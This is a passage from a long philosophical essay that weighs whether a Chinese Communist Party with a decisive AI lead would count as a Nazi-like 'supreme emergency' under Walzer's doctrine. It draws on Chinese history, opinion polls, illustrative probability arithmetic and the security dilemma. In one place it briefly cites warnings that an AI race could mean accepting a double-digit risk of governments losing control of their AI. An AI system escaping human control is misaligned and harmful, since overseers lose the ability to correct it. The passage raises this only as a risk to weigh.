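In the summer of 1959, Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned him that the policy was failing. Mao purged Peng and renewed the campaign, and 1960 was the worst year of the famine. Dikötter quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill. Other historians reply that Mao was talking about halving the number of industrial projects. If they are right, the best-known evidence that he welcomed the deaths no longer supports that claim, but he still continued the campaign after Peng's warning.

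The party also killed deliberately. Mao himself said that the campaign against "counter-revolutionaries" in the early 1950s executed about 700,000 people, and historians commonly estimate that between one and two million people died in the Cultural Revolution after 1966. Some killings in the countryside wiped out whole families because of their class label. The claim that the CCP has no record of mass killing could be true only of the party since Mao.

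Whether these deaths count against today's party depends on the claim being made. On Walzer's account, they cannot give any state a cause for war now, because war must respond to evil the regime is still doing. They are also a poor guide to what the present leaders want. Deng Xiaoping dismantled the communes, and the party has since presided over one of the largest reductions in poverty in history. Xi's family suffered under Mao, who purged his father in 1962.

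The Great Leap famine is useful as evidence about China's political system. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the famine lasted so long because China had no free press or opposition to force the government to admit what was happening. China still has neither. The party conceded in 1981 that the Great Leap had caused "serious losses", without giving a death toll, and Xi has since made it riskier to write critically about the party's past. The pressure on officials to meet targets has also survived almost unchanged. During the Leap, officials met their grain quotas whatever the harvest. The Uyghur Tribunal found that superiors in Xinjiang set targets and rewarded or punished officials according to how well they met them, and that some people were detained to meet those targets.

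If Sandin is right that a disaster's cause matters less than the disaster itself, this is the more worrying part of the Maoist record. A government can kill tens of millions of people without wanting to if nobody can tell it to stop. The people it governs are the first to face that danger, and the Chinese have suffered from it far more often than anyone else.

### China's wars

The record abroad is much shorter. Mao approved North Korea's plan to invade the South in 1950. That October, as American-led UN forces approached the Chinese border, he sent in his own army, which drove them back and briefly captured Seoul. The UN General Assembly condemned China as an aggressor. The war killed some two to three million people and preserved one of the world's cruellest governments. But China did not annex or rule North Korea, and its last troops left in 1958.

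In October 1962 China attacked India along their disputed border in the Himalayas. Indian defences in the east collapsed, and about 3,000 Indian soldiers were killed or went missing. A month later China declared a ceasefire and withdrew from nearly everything it had taken in the east. It kept Aksai Chin, a high desert in the west through which it had already built a road.

China invaded Vietnam in February 1979 to punish it for overthrowing the Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists whose rule had killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. China had been the Khmer Rouge's main foreign supporter. More than 200,000 Chinese troops crossed the border, destroyed several towns and left within a month. Estimates of the dead on both sides run to tens of thousands. Backing the Khmer Rouge is probably the worst thing the People's Republic has done to foreigners. China armed the Khmer Rouge but did not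 design the genocide they carried out.

China has not fought a war since, though it has used force at sea and on its border with India. Its navy took the western Paracel Islands from South Vietnam in 1974 and killed 64 Vietnamese in a clash over a reef in 1988. In 2016 an international tribunal rejected most of China's claims in the South China Sea. China ignored the ruling, and its coast guard now rams Philippine boats and sprays them with water cannon. A Filipino sailor lost a thumb in one such encounter in June 2024. On the Indian border, a brawl with clubs and stones in 2020 killed 20 Indian soldiers and, by China's count, four Chinese.

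China has put military pressure on Taiwan since the 1950s. It shelled Taiwan-held islands near the mainland coast in 1954 and 1958, and fired missiles into the sea around Taiwan before Taiwan's first direct presidential election in 1996. Since 2022, it has held several military exercises that encircled Taiwan.

Germany took over or overran eleven countries between March 1938 and May 1941, from Austria to Greece. The People's Republic has not ended the independence of any state that other countries recognized in more than 75 years. Nor has it sent squads to murder the educated class of a defeated nation, as Germany did in Poland. This difference in conduct abroad is the strongest reason to think the comparison fails, and it would remain even if the worst accounts of Xinjiang were true.

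A sceptic can answer that China behaved well because it was weak. For most of this time it faced the United States at sea and the Soviet Union on land, so conquest would have been suicidal. Weakness explains why China did not invade Japan, but it explains less about why China withdrew after defeating India in 1962, whereas Hitler did not return territory after a victory. Even so, winter was closing the mountain passes and American weapons were arriving when China withdrew.

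Tibet is a closer precedent for Taiwan than India is, because Beijing regards both Tibet and Taiwan as part of China but regards India, apart from the disputed borderlands, as foreign. After China took Tibet, its army stayed, the promised autonomy lasted eight years, and the government set about remaking Tibetan society.

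## Whether greater power can make up for less murderous aims

Most Tibetans survived the Chinese conquest, but they lost control of their country and of much of their religious life. Suppose a lead in AI let the CCP do something similar to peoples it has never claimed to govern. Its rule would probably be much less murderous than German rule in Poland, but it could cover more of the world than Hitler's armies reached, and it might never end. Whether that would make the CCP an ultimate threat depends partly on whether subjugation is the kind of harm Walzer had in mind.

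### Subjugation without mass killing

Walzer calls Nazism "so murderous, so degrading even to those who might survive". Here the degradation is in addition to the murder, so the phrase doesn't help much with the case of a conqueror who degrades people but leaves them alive. Walzer also says that a world in which whole peoples are "enslaved or massacred" would be unbearable, which is more helpful because "or" implies that enslavement would be enough. The words "enslaved or" are missing when Primoratz quotes this sentence from the third edition, but they are in the fourth. Primoratz discusses enslavement separately, so his argument still holds, but someone who knew Walzer only from that quotation would think the doctrine narrower than it is.

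A ruler whose machines did the work would have little use for slaves, which removes one motive for conquest but also one reason to keep conquered people alive. Germany let about two million Soviet prisoners of war die by early 1942, then began to treat the rest somewhat better because it was short of workers. A regime with sufficiently advanced AI would never have such a shortage. The survival of the people it conquered would depend much more on what it wanted for them, so greater power would make its aims matter more.

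In *Emergency Ethics*, Walzer borrows Edmund Burke's picture of a political community as a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn. In a passage that Primoratz quotes, he says the greatest loss comes when an enemy threatens a community's "ongoingness", and not just its territory, "governmental structure", prestige or honour. A foreign power that replaced an elected government with a dictatorship would change the governmental structure. On this passage alone, that would be a severe loss but not the greatest one.

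Communities do outlast their institutions, though in a democracy it can be hard to separate the form of government from the way of life, since people who can vote, sue the state and insult its leaders live differently from people who can't. After Soviet tanks ended the Prague Spring in 1968, Czechs lived for 21 years under a government that Moscow had imposed. When it fell, they were still recognizably the same people, and many remembered what they wanted back.

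The CCP's policies in Xinjiang and Tibet go further, because they aim to make children grow up different from their parents. Walzer's remark about coercive transformation fits these policies well, and so does his phrase "the disappearance of people like us", although he may have meant that the people would also die.

Walzer later set a stricter standard for terrorism. According to Primoratz, when Walzer reprinted an older essay on the subject in 2004, he added that terrorism by a stateless group might be justified in a supreme emergency, but only against a threat of genocide. He thought no recent terrorists had faced such a threat, and said they were "reaching for political success". This standard leaves out enslavement. Perhaps Walzer had come to think that only genocide was grave enough, or perhaps he was holding stateless groups to a higher standard than governments, which is the bias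 Coady had complained about.

The best argument for counting subjugation comes from the political theorist Toby Reiner's *‘Supreme Emergencies’, ontological holism, and rights to communal membership* (2015), which defends Walzer against critics who say he cares more about communities than about the people in them. Reiner replies that Walzer values a community only because of what it does for its members. Each community is a moral world that shapes who its members are, so every member has an interest of the highest order in belonging to one that governs itself. On this account, a conqueror can take something essential from people without killing anybody.

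Reiner's emphasis on self-government suggests that even losing independence might be a moral disaster, which seems too strong. The Poles had no independent state from 1795 to 1918, and for much of that time Russia and Prussia tried to turn their children into Russians and Germans. The children mostly stayed Polish. In Warsaw in the 1880s, women barred by law from university, including the future Marie Curie, studied at a secret one that kept moving between private flats. Losing independence harmed the Poles but did not destroy their moral world, so Reiner's account is more persuasive about forced transformation than about the loss of independence.

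However, the secret university could exist only because the Russian police could not watch every flat. A regime that automated its repression might be able to, so AI might make forced assimilation succeed where earlier empires failed. The regime would not have to last forever, since two or three generations might be enough.

According to Reiner, the philosopher Henry Shue draws a different line, between a "physical" national emergency, in which a people faces extermination or enslavement, and a "political" one, in which it faces the loss of independence. Shue accepts that a physical emergency might count as a supreme emergency but denies that a political one would. Primoratz agrees that the loss of independence would not count, but he also excludes enslavement, partly because people can recover from it. Shue thought it conceivable that civilization would have recovered even from a Nazi victory,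 but did not think this made the threat much less severe.

A tyranny that AI made permanent would weaken Primoratz's case, but he could still say that people would rather be enslaved than dead. Shue's view would hardly change, because he never relied on the hope that people could recover from tyranny.

| What a dominant rival might impose | Walzer | Shue | Primoratz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of independence, with daily life mostly unchanged | Unclear, but probably not enough | Not enough | Not enough |
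| Forced remaking of a people's way of life | Possibly enough | Unclear | Not enough |
| Enslavement | Enough in 1977 | Might be enough | Not enough |
| Expulsion from the homeland | Probably enough | Unclear | Enough |
| Extermination | Enough | Might be enough | Enough |

A lower threshold would also apply to many people who have nothing to do with AI. Nathanson argues, in a passage Primoratz quotes, that people who live for years under brutal rule are likely to see their situation as a supreme emergency, and he doubts that Walzer could show they were wrong. That description would cover most North Koreans. Coady thinks that the exemption is persuasive only because it is rare, and that every extension weakens it.

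The Uyghurs are the hardest case for anyone who wants to count forced transformation as an ultimate threat. If it would make the CCP such a threat to Americans in the future, it must already make the CCP one to the Uyghurs, whose way of life the state is changing by force. They would therefore meet the nature criterion today, and Primoratz holds that a stateless people has the same claim to the exemption as a state. Few people who fear China would want a doctrine under which a Uyghur group could even begin to justify an attack like the one at Kunming station in 2014. Such a justification would still fail, because stabbing passengers does nothing to save Uyghur culture.

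### What power adds

Greater power can spread a harm over more people, or it can make the harm itself worse. Spreading the harm probably can't make up for less murderous aims. Walzer thinks a Nazi-like danger would be of the same kind even if it were aimed at Britain alone. If he is right, spreading a lesser harm over more countries should not change its kind either. His doubt that large nations have more licence than small ones also supports this conclusion.

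In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron asks whether a supreme emergency must threaten the extinction of a society or of a whole civilization. If it must threaten a whole civilization, a rival's reach would matter a great deal. But both possibilities involve extinction, and a state that dominated every country without destroying any of them would not threaten extinction.

The better argument is that domination is different in kind when it leaves no country outside it. In October 1943 Danes ferried about 7,000 Jews to neutral Sweden. Czech dissidents published their books in Toronto and listened to news broadcast from Munich. Eastern Europeans could see that other countries lived differently, and the Soviet government had to compete with those countries. A state with a decisive strategic advantage over everyone could end all of this. Each nation under its rule would then be worse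 off than if it alone had been conquered, because nobody could shelter its exiles, keep its books in print or come to its rescue.

This is probably the strongest case for saying that greater power can make up for less murderous aims, but it still requires a state that wants to rule in this way. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it produced close to half the world's manufactured goods. This alarmed many people, including some in Washington, but it did not make the United States resemble Nazi Germany.

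The three readings of Walzer's example treat power differently. If only Nazism can be an ultimate threat, no amount of power could make China one. On the resemblance reading, more power makes a rival more like Nazi Germany in one respect, but a critic would still have to find similarities in its aims and actions. Doubling a rival's power would not halve the cruelty required for it to count as an ultimate threat.

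On the threshold reading, the answer depends on where the threshold is. If it is extermination or enslavement, power makes no difference unless the rival would use it to exterminate or enslave people. If forced transformation is enough, the CCP would meet the threshold by doing abroad what it has done in Xinjiang and Tibet. If the loss of independence is enough, power is almost sufficient by itself, because any state that dominated all the others, whether China or the United States, would take away much of their independence. Walzer used a threshold that low only to defend nuclear deterrence. Applying it here would reveal something important about decisive strategic advantages but very little about the CCP.

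### An example with invented numbers

Some arithmetic shows how much depends on these definitions. The numbers here are invented, and nobody should take them as estimates. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the CCP gains a decisive lead in AI. If it does, suppose there is a 0.3 chance that it uses the lead to rule peoples it does not now claim, which leaves out Taiwan. And if it rules them, suppose there is a 0.1 chance that its rule is of the Nazi kind, meaning that it exterminates, expels or enslaves whole peoples. The chance of all three is

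0.3 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.009,

or 0.9 percent, which is about 1 in 110.

If any subjugation counts as an ultimate threat, then every case in which the CCP rules other peoples qualifies. The last number becomes 1, and the answer is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If only forced transformation or worse counts, the answer falls in between. For example, if 40 percent of the cases met that standard, it would be 3.6 percent.

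Two people could therefore agree on every fact about AI and China and still give answers that differ by a factor of ten because they define an ultimate evil differently, and no intelligence report could settle that. A disagreement about the technology can matter as much. Someone who put the chance of a decisive lead at 0.03 would get 0.09 percent on the narrow definition and 0.9 percent on the broad one. Arguments about the CCP's character would not help to settle the disagreement about the technology either.

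Of the 9 percent probability under the broad definition, 8.1 percentage points come from cases in which the CCP rules other peoples without exterminating, expelling or enslaving them. Each widening of the definition makes the danger more likely, but the outcomes it covers are less terrible on average. Someone who says there is a 9 percent chance of something as bad as a Nazi victory therefore has to argue that the milder cases are as bad as those in the narrow definition.

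The same calculation gives a much higher figure for Nazi Germany. Suppose the chance of a German victory in 1940 was also 0.3. The chance that Germany would rule other peoples was 1, because it already did. With hindsight, the chance that victory would have brought rule of the worst kind was at least 0.9. The result is 0.3 × 1 × 0.9, or 27 percent, thirty times the figure for the CCP. A cautious observer in 1940 who did not trust the forecasts might have put the last chance at 0.5, which would still give 15 percent.

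More power cannot close this gap. Even if the CCP were certain to gain a decisive lead, the chance of Nazi-like rule would be only 0.3 × 0.1, or 3 percent. This result depends on the numbers chosen for the CCP's aims. Someone who thinks they are too low can raise them, but would then be arguing about the CCP's aims rather than its power.

A defender might answer that the numbers are not independent, because absolute power could make rulers crueller. If it raised the chance of Nazi-like rule from 10 to 50 percent, and the lead were certain, the chance of disaster would be 15 percent, the same as the cautious observer's figure for Germany. Power may have this effect, though nobody has ever held enough of it to test the claim. But if it affects rulers in general, the figures for every other government would have to rise too.

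A 0.9 percent risk is still large enough to guard against. People insure their houses against fires less likely than that. A state that believed it faced a 0.9 percent chance of Nazi-like rule could reasonably spend a great deal on spies, computer security and alliances, and could restrict what it sold to the rival. It could do all this without killing civilians, so it wouldn't need Walzer's exemption.

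### A small chance of an immeasurable evil

Walzer would probably dislike this exercise, since he refused to put numbers on the decision to bomb German cities. He also objects to such calculations on moral grounds. To show how grotesque they are, he imagines killing 278,966 civilians to save a larger number, and notes that he made the figure up. But he says he is unsure how different figures would affect the argument "unless they were very different". Figures that differ by a factor of ten are very different, so even he might agree that it matters whether subjugation counts.

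The word "immeasurable" causes a bigger problem than the invented numbers. If an evil is beyond measure, then a 0.9 percent chance of it is as bad as a 9 percent chance, and so is one chance in a million. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that any chance of infinite happiness makes it rational to live as a believer. Applied to war, this reasoning would let a government do almost anything to almost any rival, since there is always some chance that a hostile state will become like Nazi Germany.

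This reasoning also defeats itself, because what a state does to prevent one immeasurable evil may cause another. Rendall and colleagues quote the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and the technology executives Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who warn that in an AI race, the thinking behind "Better dead than Red" could lead officials who cannot bear to fall behind to accept a "double-digit risk" of losing control of their own AI. Walzer himself calls the loss of a community greater than any other except the destruction of humanity.

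Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing China would cut the chance of Nazi-like Chinese rule from 0.9 to 0.3 percent but add one percentage point to the chance of human extinction, through either a war or a loss of control over AI. Racing would then do more expected harm than good even if Nazi-like rule were as bad as extinction. Racing looks much better on the broad definition, under which it might cut the chance of subjugation from 9 to 3 percent. But most of the subjugation it prevented would be less bad than extinction, because people could live under it.

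Primoratz objects that Walzer's wager gives too little weight to what the leader is about to do. He would permit an attack on civilians only with very strong reasons to believe both that it would avert the disaster and that nothing else would. Without such reasons, "we must desist", however terrible the danger.

Primoratz is writing about the means, but it would be sensible to ask the same of the danger itself. A leader would need strong evidence that the rival would do something unbearable before the gravity of the evil could count in favour of extreme measures. The British had such evidence in 1940 from occupied Poland. A 0.9 percent chance, or even a 9 percent chance, would fall far short, though either might justify a good deal of ordinary caution. Without this requirement, leaders could claim the exemption merely by imagining a terrible enough danger. The requirement departs somewhat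 from Walzer's text, but it fits his insistence that a leader's view of the danger must not be hysterical or self-serving.

Walzer also notes that "a wager is not an experiment". A leader who bombs cities and wins may never find out whether the bombing was needed. The same would be true of a state that took extreme measures against China. If the CCP never tried to rule anyone else, supporters would say the measures had worked, and critics would say the CCP had never meant to try.

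### Worse than an American lead

Many people who would not call the CCP an ultimate threat still think a Chinese lead in AI would be worse than an American one. They may well be right, since voters, courts and the press restrain American leaders at least somewhat, even abroad.

A Chinese lead could be far more dangerous than an American one without being an ultimate threat. To use invented numbers, suppose again that there is a 3 percent chance of Nazi-like rule if China gains a decisive lead. Suppose also that if the United States gained one, there would be a 10 percent chance that it would use the lead to rule other peoples, and a 2 percent chance that this rule would be Nazi-like. The American risk would then be 0.2 percent. A Chinese lead would be fifteen times as likely to lead to Nazi-like rule, but there would still be a 97 percent chance that it would not.

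Walzer's list of what a defeat might bring also shows the difference. Heavy indemnities are worse than a loss of face for the leaders, and political reconstruction is usually worse than indemnities. Each worse outcome is a good reason to fight harder, but most of them fall far short of a supreme emergency. A victory for the Kaiser would have been much worse for the Belgians than the Allied victory was, but Walzer does not rank the Kaiser with Hitler.

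The claim that the alternative is worse is easily confused with the claim that it is unbearable. The title of Aschenbrenner's chapter on China, "The Free World Must Prevail", could mean either, and he gives reasons for both. If his fear of a dictatorship that never ends came true, it would do much to show that the alternative is unbearable. Rendall and colleagues call this fear reasonable, given how much a superintelligence could do to coerce and manipulate people. They add that an American monopoly could empower dictators inside the United States.

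If they are right, a Chinese lead and an American lead could both be ultimate threats, and the Chinese lead could still be worse. It is also possible that neither would be an ultimate threat. An American lead could be more dangerous if Washington was more careless about keeping control of its AI, and Rendall and colleagues say that the Trump administration has shown little concern about this while promising "global AI dominance". Whether a Chinese lead would be an ultimate threat is therefore a separate question from whether it would be worse than an American one.

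The comparison also leaves out the possibility that nobody gains a decisive lead. Someone asked to choose between Chinese and American dominance will often choose American dominance, and may then feel committed to securing it. But the same person might prefer a world in which several states have advanced AI and none can dominate the rest.

The two questions also matter for different decisions. A government deciding which countries may buy its best chips, or which to share its research with, needs to know only whose lead would be worse. It can act on a modest difference and reverse the decision later. Only a government that wanted to override noncombatant immunity would also have to show that the rival was an ultimate threat.

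## How the threat looks to third countries and to the rival

Walzer says that wartime claims that civilization is at risk are "only sometimes plausible to the detached observer," but he expects nearly everyone to agree that Nazism was such a threat. So anyone who thinks the CCP is a comparable threat should ask whether it looks that way to people outside the US-China quarrel. Walzer's observer is a careful judge rather than a typical poll respondent, but polls are the best evidence of what large numbers of outsiders think.

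### What other countries fear

Between February and May 2026, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked 42,151 people in 36 countries outside the United States whether their opinions of China and the United States were very favorable, somewhat favorable, somewhat unfavorable or very unfavorable (Pew Research Center, 2026). *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S.* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports that China was rated more favorably in most of these countries. The United States was rated more favorably in only six: Israel, Japan, India, South Korea, the Philippines and Poland.

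This partly reflects how people see Washington. Across 20 countries that Pew has surveyed every year since 2023, the median share with a favourable view of the United States fell from 58 to 36 percent, while the share for China rose from 32 to 46 percent. People who like China do not necessarily admire its government. A median of only 26 percent said that the Chinese government respects its people's freedoms, compared with 39 percent for the American government.

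People can also dislike a country without fearing it. In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked 31,938 adults in 25 countries an open-ended question about which country posed the greatest threat to their own. *People in Many Countries Consider the U.S. an Important Ally* reports that China was the most common answer in Australia, Japan and the United States, and Russia in most of Europe. The United States came first in six countries and tied for first in two more.

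Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults which country was the greatest threat, and then how much of a threat it posed to the economy and to national security. Multiplying the share who named a country by the share of that group who thought it a great danger to their national security gives the share of all adults who did both.

| Who fears whom | Named it as the greatest threat | Of these, saw a great deal of threat to national security | Share of all adults |
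|---|---|---|---|
| Poles, Russia | 81% | 72% | 58% |
| Mexicans, the United States | 68% | 56% | 38% |
| Canadians, the United States | 59% | 53% | 31% |
| Japanese, China | 53% | 54% | 29% |
| Australians, China | 52% | 50% | 26% |
| Americans, China | 42% | 61% | 26% |

By this measure, Canadians feared the United States about as much as the Japanese feared China. Hardly any of those Canadians can have expected Americans to exterminate or enslave them, so a high score does not show that people see a Nazi-like enemy.

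Fear of China is strongest among neighbours that have territorial disputes with it. *Views of China and Xi Are Improving Globally* (Silver, Schulman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Filipinos now name China as their top threat and 86 percent worry about its territorial disputes. In Indonesia, Thailand, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka, about one person in ten or fewer names China. Pew's figures do not separate people who fear for Filipino fishing grounds from those who fear an invasion of Manila.

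Pew asked people in 17 middle-income countries how much the United States and China interfere in other countries' affairs, which is the closest it comes to asking about domination. A median of 75 percent said the United States interferes a great deal or a fair amount, and 45 percent said so of China. Pew did not ask whether anyone expected either country to destroy their nation.

Southeast Asian specialists are more evenly divided than the public. Each year the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore asks officials, academics, business people and others whether the region should side with China or the United States if it had to choose. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China, and in 2025, 52.3 percent chose the United States.

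The Democracy Perception Index covers more countries than Pew does. The polling firm Nira Data surveyed 94,146 people in 98 countries in March and April 2026 for a pro-democracy foundation set up by a former head of NATO. The index scores each country's image from −100 to +100. *Global perceptions of US fall below Russia under Trump, survey finds* (Calero, 2026) reports scores of +7 for China, −11 for Russia and −16 for the United States. *Global democracy perception of US collapses* (Aris, 2026) reports that Europeans rated China lower, at −14, but rated the United States at −35. When respondents were asked whether they agreed more with China or Taiwan, Taiwan led in 41 countries and China in 38, and 38 percent of respondents worldwide did not know.

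Press reports conflict about which country people named as the greatest threat to the world. Calero, writing for Reuters, puts the United States third, after Russia and Israel. In *Major study shows world sees USA as biggest threat, and prefers China*, Geopolitical Economy Report, an outlet hostile to American foreign policy, puts the United States first in 65 of 84 countries. Neither report puts China near the top, and the second ranks it first only in Japan.

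Smaller polls had similar results. In European Pravda's *Poll* (2026) of six EU countries, 70 percent saw Russia as a threat, 36 percent the United States and 29 percent China. In YouGov's summer 2026 *International survey*, Australians named the United States more than any other country as the greatest threat to global peace, although in 2025 far more of them had told Pew that China was the greatest threat to Australia. They may have changed their minds, or they may think the country most likely to start a war is not the one most likely to harm them.

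Americans are also divided about China. Pew Research Center's *Republicans’ views of the U.S.-China relationship differ sharply by age* shows that 55 percent of Republicans aged 50 and over called China an enemy in January 2026, compared with 10 percent of Democrats under 50. In both groups, most of those who did not call it an enemy called it a competitor.

### How far to trust the observers

People around the world do not all fear and abhor the CCP. That counts against treating the comparison with Nazism as obvious, but it is weak evidence that the CCP is harmless. None of these questions was about a China with a decisive lead in AI, which most respondents have probably never thought about.

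The most detached observers tend to know the least about China. In Pakistan, 79 percent of respondents told Pew that the Chinese government respects its people's freedoms, although most of the people it interned in Xinjiang were Muslims, as most Pakistanis are. Pakistan depends on Chinese loans and weapons, and its government voted in 2022 against debating the UN's report on Xinjiang. Its newspapers have little reason to dwell on the subject. People in Japan and the Philippines know more about Chinese power, but they are hardly detached.

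Pew found that people in poorer countries generally think better of China, with a correlation of −0.50 between income per person and favourable views. Trade and investment may explain some of this. Governments also influence what people hear. Chinese citizens rate their political system highly in the Democracy Perception Index, but Democracy Without Borders' *Survey* repeats the index's warning that such answers may reflect state-controlled information.

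The test would not have worked very well in the 1930s. David Lloyd George, who had led Britain to victory over Germany in 1918, visited Hitler in 1936 and afterward called him the George Washington of Germany. Ordinary people were sometimes harder to fool. In a British poll after the Munich agreement of 1938, 93 percent said they did not believe Hitler's claim that he had no more territorial ambitions in Europe. The *News Chronicle*, which had commissioned the poll, chose not to print that result.

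People under colonial rule had another reason to judge the threat differently. Subhas Chandra Bose, a former president of the Indian National Congress, went to Berlin in 1941 to seek German help against the British. He cared more about British rule in India than about German rule in Poland. A worldwide poll in 1940 would probably have found many people who shared his priorities, so Walzer's "we" may never have included everyone. Outsiders' opinions are most useful for correcting the natural bias of a country at war, and much less useful for predicting what its enemy will do.

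### Whether the enemy may use the doctrine too

*Threat and Opportunity* (2026), by The Carter Center and Emory University, draws on surveys of 1,428 and 2,506 people in China in 2025. It reports that 73 percent of respondents regarded the United States as a threat to China's national security, and that their main concerns were Taiwan and trade. They too get much of their news from a government with a stake in how they see the United States, but their leaders may well share their fear.

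In *Reflections on “Supreme Emergency”*, Waldron raises the possibility that Walzer's doctrine applies neutrally, so that "our enemies" could use it as well. The ordinary rules of war, such as noncombatant immunity, bind both armies regardless of which is in the right, partly because each believes that it is. If supreme emergency is the same sort of rule, China may invoke it against the United States.

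Chinese officials already describe American policy in terms that could support such a claim. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. A Chinese foreign ministry paper on American hegemony, published the month before, accused Washington of holding back Chinese technology companies to protect its own monopoly. Neither statement claims a supreme emergency, so the argument Beijing could make from them is an inference.

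China's leaders could see the United States as the threat. The US government says openly that it wants to dominate AI, and in 2024 Amodei proposed that democracies use AI to gain military superiority over their adversaries. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could overcome nuclear arsenals, an American lead would strip China of its deterrent. The United States is the only country to have dropped atomic bombs on cities. In 2003 it invaded Iraq over weapons that turned out not to exist, and in the past year it has gone to war with Iran and threatened to take Greenland from an ally. China's leaders also remember their country's century of humiliation by foreigners with better weapons. They could conclude that they must stop the American lead by any means before it becomes permanent.

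This argument is at least as good as many that governments have made in earlier wars. Its weakness is that no American government has proposed to exterminate, expel or enslave the Chinese. A hostile Washington would most likely aim to end the party's rule, a political reconstruction that the Chinese people would survive. On a strict reading of the nature criterion, Beijing therefore does not face a supreme emergency.

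China has a much better case for claiming a supreme emergency if the loss of independence is enough to count as one, because a decisive strategic advantage would threaten other countries' independence whoever held it. Lowering the threshold to cover the threat from China therefore lowers it for China too. American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had hidden inside systems that run water, power and transport in the United States. A doctrine broad enough to excuse an American attack on Chinese civilians would also excuse Beijing for using that access to cut off water to American cities.

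### Whether the form of government breaks the symmetry

Rawls would not let the CCP make this argument. He gives the exemption only to well-ordered societies, and the internment of the Uyghurs would rule China out. A stronger reason to treat the two sides differently is that losing to a democracy has usually been easier to survive. West Germans elected their own parliament four years after the Nazis surrendered, and the American occupation of Japan ended in 1952, whereas Tibetans have been under Chinese rule for three-quarters of a century.

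The best reply is the case of the Soviet Union in 1941. Stalin's government had starved millions of its own people and shot hundreds of thousands more, so on Rawls's terms it could not have invoked the exemption. Yet the people it ruled were the intended victims of the Hunger Plan and Generalplan Ost, and they faced a supreme emergency as clearly as anyone ever has. A doctrine that covered the British in 1940 but not the Ukrainians and Russians in 1941 would leave people to die because a tyrant ruled them.

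The reply seems right about who can *face* an ultimate threat. But democracies' record as victors is still evidence of what they would do if they won, though that record is mixed for people outside Europe and Japan. China's form of government therefore makes an American fear of Chinese victory more reasonable than a Chinese fear of American victory, but it doesn't give Americans a right that the Chinese lack.

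A state's being in the wrong might be a better reason to deny it the exemption than its being undemocratic. About 12 million Germans fled or were driven from their homes in eastern Europe between 1944 and 1950, a moral disaster by Primoratz's standard. Few people would say that this disaster excused Germany for firing rockets at London in 1944. The rockets could not have prevented the expulsions, and Germany had started the war that led to them. By the same reasoning, a state that attacked first over AI could hardly use the danger it had brought on itself as an excuse.

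Waldron's own reading avoids some of these problems. He thinks Walzer was "thinking aloud" about what happens when the stakes are so high that the ordinary restraints stop being workable, not proposing to change the laws of war. On this reading, Walzer gives no one a licence to break the restraints, so the enemy cannot claim the same licence. But the restraints could still fail for either side, and they could fail because a government was frightened, with or without good reason.

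### The security dilemma

Governments can frighten each other without meaning to, even if neither wants anything the other has. In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma. A state that feels unsafe arms itself. Its neighbour cannot be sure that the weapons are for defence, so it arms too, which gives the first state more to fear.

Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell a defensive weapon from an offensive one. A border fort is recognizably defensive because it can't be used to invade. An AI model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair their own systems or help hackers break into someone else's, and a foreign government cannot easily see which it is being used for. If officials also believe that whoever gets ahead may win everything,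 they have a strong reason to move first.

Trade restrictions have followed this pattern, and each government could honestly describe all its own steps as defensive. In October 2022 Washington limited sales of advanced chips to China, mainly to keep them from the Chinese military. Beijing saw this as an attempt to hold down its economy and spent more on making its own chips. In 2025, amid new American tariffs and export controls, it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American weapons and factories need. Many in Washington took this as proof that China was willing to use trade as a weapon.

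Mistaken beliefs about who is ahead add to the pressure. In June 2026, 36 percent of Americans thought China was more advanced in AI and only 12 percent thought the United States was, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*. The best estimates put the United States ahead. A public that thinks its country is behind is likely to support measures that look to Beijing like the leader trying to finish off its rival.

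Calling the rival a new Nazi Germany would probably make all this worse. Most people now think the Allies were right to refuse any settlement with Hitler, so a government compared to his may conclude that no concession would satisfy the people making the comparison. Its conciliatory gestures would look to them like Hitler's promises at Munich, so it would have less reason to make any and more reason to arm.

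Something similar happened in 1983. In March, President Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire". In November, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet forces went on alert in case it was cover for a real attack. Historians disagree about how close the two sides came to war. Reagan later wrote that he was surprised to learn how many Soviet leaders feared the United States. His speeches became warmer in 1984.

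Reassuring a rival that wants conquest can do as much harm as threatening one that is frightened, because either makes the rival more dangerous. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, treated Hitler as a man with grievances whom he could reassure, and each concession made Germany stronger. The right policy depends on which kind of rival a state faces, and calling the rival Nazi assumes that it wants conquest.

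One way to find out whether a rival is mainly frightened or bent on conquest is to offer limits that bind both sides. A frightened government has something to gain from them, while one bent on conquest should refuse or cheat. Britain tried this in 1935 with a treaty that held the German navy to 35 percent of the size of the British navy. Hitler accepted it, then renounced it in April 1939. Limits on AI would therefore need inspectors, and inspection would be harder than it was for navies because a copy of an AI model is much harder to find than a battleship.
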